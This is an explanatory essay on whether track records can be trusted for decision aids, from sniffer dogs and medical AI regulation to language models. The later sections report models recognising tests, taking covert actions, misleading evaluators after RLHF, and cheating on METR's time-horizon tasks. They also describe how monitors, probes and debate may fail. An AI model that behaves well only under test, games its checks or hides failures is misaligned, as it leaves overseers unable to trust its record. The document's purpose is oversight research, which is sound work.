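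Controlled tests can also mislead if the person running the aid knows the right answer. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 teams of dogs and handlers who searched for drugs, explosives or both. Each team completed eight short searches. The researchers told handlers that in some searches a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. In some, they also hid food or toys to attract the dog. There were no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was wrong.

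The handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of the 144 searches. They reported more alerts at the marked locations than at the places where only food or toys were hidden, so their beliefs seem to have mattered more than the distracting smells. The dogs may have responded to unintentional cues from the handlers, or the handlers may have reported alerts that didn't happen. The experiment could not measure how well the dogs find real drugs, but it shows that an alert may only reflect what the officer already believed.

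Harris asked the US Supreme Court whether Aldo's training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are. The court replied that he should have raised this at his trial. Blind testing seems essential to the court's reasoning, because a controlled test is better than a field record only if the handler cannot cue the dog.

Someone who knows the diagnosis can affect a CT program's track record, even though the program can't read a doctor's body language. They might leave out a poor-quality scan after seeing that the program got it wrong. A doctor who knows about an alert may search harder for cancer and find more of it, which makes the alerts look more accurate. Researchers can prevent both problems by setting the rules for including scans in advance and hiding the program's output from whoever makes the diagnosis. These steps don't address the separate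 problem of an aid that can recognise when it is being tested.

### What medical regulators require

Regulators ask for controlled evidence before a company sells a device and for field evidence afterwards. These requirements apply to AI devices in general and include no special rules for features the user cannot perceive.

| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For most AI devices, evidence of substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the regulator can order further studies of some devices |
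| European Union | A clinical evaluation of the device's performance, benefits and risks | Manufacturers monitor every device and report serious incidents, and must update safety reports regularly for all but the lowest-risk class |

The American standard of substantial equivalence requires a new device to be as safe and effective as an existing one with the same intended use. It does not always require a trial in patients. In nonbinding draft guidance issued in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that companies test AI devices on data separate from the training data, report results for relevant subgroups and describe any plans for monitoring performance.

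The FDA also has a procedure for planned updates, which it described in final guidance in August 2025. A company can submit a plan for changing the software and testing each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This is a sensible way to handle new versions if the tests in the plan are demanding enough.

Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules in June 2025, and they now resemble the European ones. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect drift. The request suggests that regulators' methods are less developed for monitoring these devices than for approving them.

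Incident reports are a particularly weak safeguard when an aid relies on features its users cannot perceive, because someone has to notice a failure before they can report it. If an aid misses a cancer on a scan that also looks normal to the radiologist, nobody has a reason to suspect a failure, even when the patient falls ill a year later. Like the cars that a detection dog wrongly passes, these patients will be absent from the record unless the hospital goes back to look for them.

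### A checklist for a sufficient record

How strong the record must be depends on what the hospital will do with the output. A modest record may justify an extra ultrasound, but surgery without a confirmatory test would need a much stronger one. The figures below come from the examples in this section, so a hospital should recalculate them for its own aid, users and patients.

| What the record should contain | Standard to meet |
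|---|---|
| Representative cases | A random or consecutive sample of the hospital's own patients, scanned on its own equipment |
| Independent outcomes | Diagnoses by people who do not know the aid's output, for patients with and without alerts |
| The user's own judgement | Recorded before the user sees the advice, along with how confident they are |
| Disagreements | Separate counts for "aid yes, user no" and "aid no, user yes"; about 31 in total are enough to show that a 93% aid beats an 84% user |
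| True cases | About 300 to measure the hit rate to within five percentage points |
| Serious failures | None in a number of cases equal to three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate |
| Calibration by group | About 250 patients for each level of risk in each important group |
| Shortcut tests | Evidence that the score does not depend on the scanner, the clinic or other incidental differences |
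| Conditions of use | The software version, equipment and type of patient to which the results apply |
| Monitoring | Regular checks of alert rates and outcomes, with limits set in advance for suspending the aid |

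## Does a record hold when the adviser can tell that it is being tested?

Relying on a track record assumes that the aid behaves in use as it did during testing. A fixed image classifier such as REDMOD gives a scan the same score whether or not anyone will check the result, so its record can stop applying only if the scans or the patients change.

General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can break the assumption in two other ways. They respond to the wording and setting of a task as well as its content, so they may behave differently when the wording or setting suggests a test. Their training also rewards high scores, and an answer can earn a high score without being right. A larger record solves neither problem. If a system fails only outside tests, 30,000 tests without a failure are no evidence of how often it fails in use.

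### What the overseer cannot observe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about AI systems that learn from the judgement of people who cannot see everything that matters. It describes a system that controls the machinery of a vault containing a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show under each plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video would look good to the owner.

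Many of these plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe looks good, but so does one in which the diamond is stolen and the camera shows a false picture. To predict that false picture, the system must somehow represent that the camera no longer shows the real room. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because it is inside the system but the owner cannot observe it.

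The owner might train another part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But the owner can supply reliable answers only for plans simple enough to understand. Two very different reporters would get all of those answers right. A "direct translator" reports what the system represents about the room, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. Training could produce either one, but mistakes in the owner's answers favour the human simulator because it reproduces them.

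The difference matters when the video misleads people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that look the same on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer in both. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt they would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated system.

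REDMOD's developers could avoid this problem by training the program on later diagnoses instead of radiologists' opinions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that developers cannot give direct feedback on answers about things they cannot observe. Its example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers had worked out by calculation before anyone saw it through a telescope in 1846. An early cancer is similar, since doctors may eventually see it. The vault's owner could also open the door and look, but by then it might be too late to save the diamond.

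Training on human judgement can reward answers that only look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers used human feedback to train models on reading and programming tasks whose answers they could check separately. They concluded that this training made the models better at convincing people than at being correct, so evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

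### Advisers who have read a hidden text

Several experiments have tested how well people can judge advice based on evidence they cannot see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. Some judges questioned one adviser who had read the story and argued for an answer chosen at random, so the adviser was wrong half the time. Others heard two advisers argue for opposite answers. The advisers could show the judge short quotations from the story, which software marked as genuine.

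Judges were right 84% of the time with two human advisers and 74% with one. When GPT-4 played the advisers, the researchers found no difference between using one adviser and two.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and selected the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. The table shows how often the judges, who again had not read the stories, chose the right answer.

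| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when two opposing advisers were both made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was, because the added persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. In 74% of the mistakes human judges made with a single adviser, they had failed to get the adviser to reveal the key evidence. It is hard to tell an honest adviser who has nothing more to show from a dishonest one who is leaving something out.

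The 78% figure does not show how well people would do with an adviser that has a good record. For example, judges who accept 90% of correct advice and reject 66% of wrong advice would score 78% in this experiment. If the adviser were right 93% of the time, the same judges would score 88%, which is less than the 93% they would get by always accepting its advice. The second adviser is most useful when the judge has no reason to trust the first.

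A hidden story also differs from an imperceptible feature in that the judges, who had not read the story, could understand any sentence from it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A radiologist cannot read a patch of texture as the judges read a quotation. If two AI advisers disagreed about what the texture meant, the radiologist would still need records of other patients to decide between them.

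### Debates without a hidden text

More recent experiments have mostly given advisers greater expertise rather than a secret text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard one adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is substantial, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right 50%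 of the time.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why results vary. They gave AI judges programming and logic problems in full, along with a stronger model's answer. A critic's objections improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But if judges must check objections to benefit from them, imperceptible features are a problem, because a judge cannot check an objection about something they cannot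 perceive.

Debate may also make it harder for a system to learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on a weaker judge model's verdicts about mathematics quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against the model's answers, the judge remained accurate throughout training. The researchers warn that without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

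### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. One sign of it is a mention of the test in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of covert actions, such as a model giving a false report about its own earlier behaviour. The models mentioned being evaluated in about 2% of their reasoning. During a separate, experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate rose from about 2% to 20.6% (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

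This awareness can make a record look better than it should. The study also trained OpenAI's o3 model to take fewer covert actions, which cut their rate from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the model mentioned being evaluated more often afterwards, so part of the improvement may have come from its recognising the tests. Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed the awareness and less common when they added it.

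How much this distorts a record depends on how many tests the model recognises. If a model never misbehaves in tests that it recognises, and otherwise misbehaves as often as it does in use, then

rate in tests = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate in use

If a model misbehaved in 5% of real cases but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised 20.6% of its tests, it would misbehave in about 4% of them, which is only slightly misleading. If it recognised 99% of its tests, it would misbehave in 0.05% of them, a hundredth of the real rate.

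However, the 20.6% figure cannot simply go into this formula. It counts what the model wrote, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. It does not show that the model behaved differently when it did mention them. It also comes from one experimental run, so it is not an estimate for the models that people use.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that this awareness has already influenced some test results. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition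 are separate abilities, which could explain why some studies find an effect and others don't. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### One model with three scores

A model can also distort its record by pursuing a high score in ways the testers did not intend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended.

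| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating counts as success in the highest figure, so it does not show that the model can do 270 hours of skilled work. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have been able to honestly solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The model might take the same shortcuts in ordinary work, so the results do not show that it cheated because it recognised a test. METR relied partly on other test results when it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

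METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record could therefore mean either that a model had improved or that its failures had become harder to find.

### Protecting the record

One protection is to check a random sample of real cases against later outcomes. If reviewers choose the sample only after the system has answered, nothing in a case can reveal whether they will check it. A hospital could do this with a cancer registry. But the method does not work if nobody ever learns the right answer, and it comes too late if a single failure would be disastrous.

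Reviewers can sometimes check part of an answer immediately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organiser can check randomly chosen requirements against fixed records without knowing how the system made the schedule. If ten of 100 requirements were broken, checking 25 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one were broken, the chance would be 25%. Reviewers also make mistakes, so each extra check adds a chance of rejecting a correct schedule. A cancer prediction is harder to check this way because a doctor may not be able to verify any part of it today.

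Testers can also try to make tests indistinguishable from use. For example, a hospital can test a scan-reading program on its ordinary patients' scans and hide the results from their doctors. This is harder for a system that can take actions, because testing how it handles a chance to do harm usually requires an artificial situation.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, called a probe, could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, with an AUC above 0.7 for every model (0.5 would be chance). The probe may, however, have detected ordinary differences in wording that did not affect the models' behaviour. Testers could use such a probe to find and remove differences between their tests and real use, but a model might still detect differences that the probe missed.

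A model's internal activity might also reveal what it represents as true, whatever answer it gives. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier research that found patterns in this activity related to whether statements were true. But a probe that reads these patterns might instead detect what people would believe, just as a reporter might learn to be a human simulator. To tell the difference, researchers need cases in which people would be wrong and the researchers know the truth. They can create some of these cases by hiding information from the evaluators, but they can't do this for questions that nobody can answer.

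*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the behaviour themselves and so knew what to reverse. A user who has only the model's answers cannot make this adjustment. METR argues that even professional evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether a model has learned to evade monitoring.
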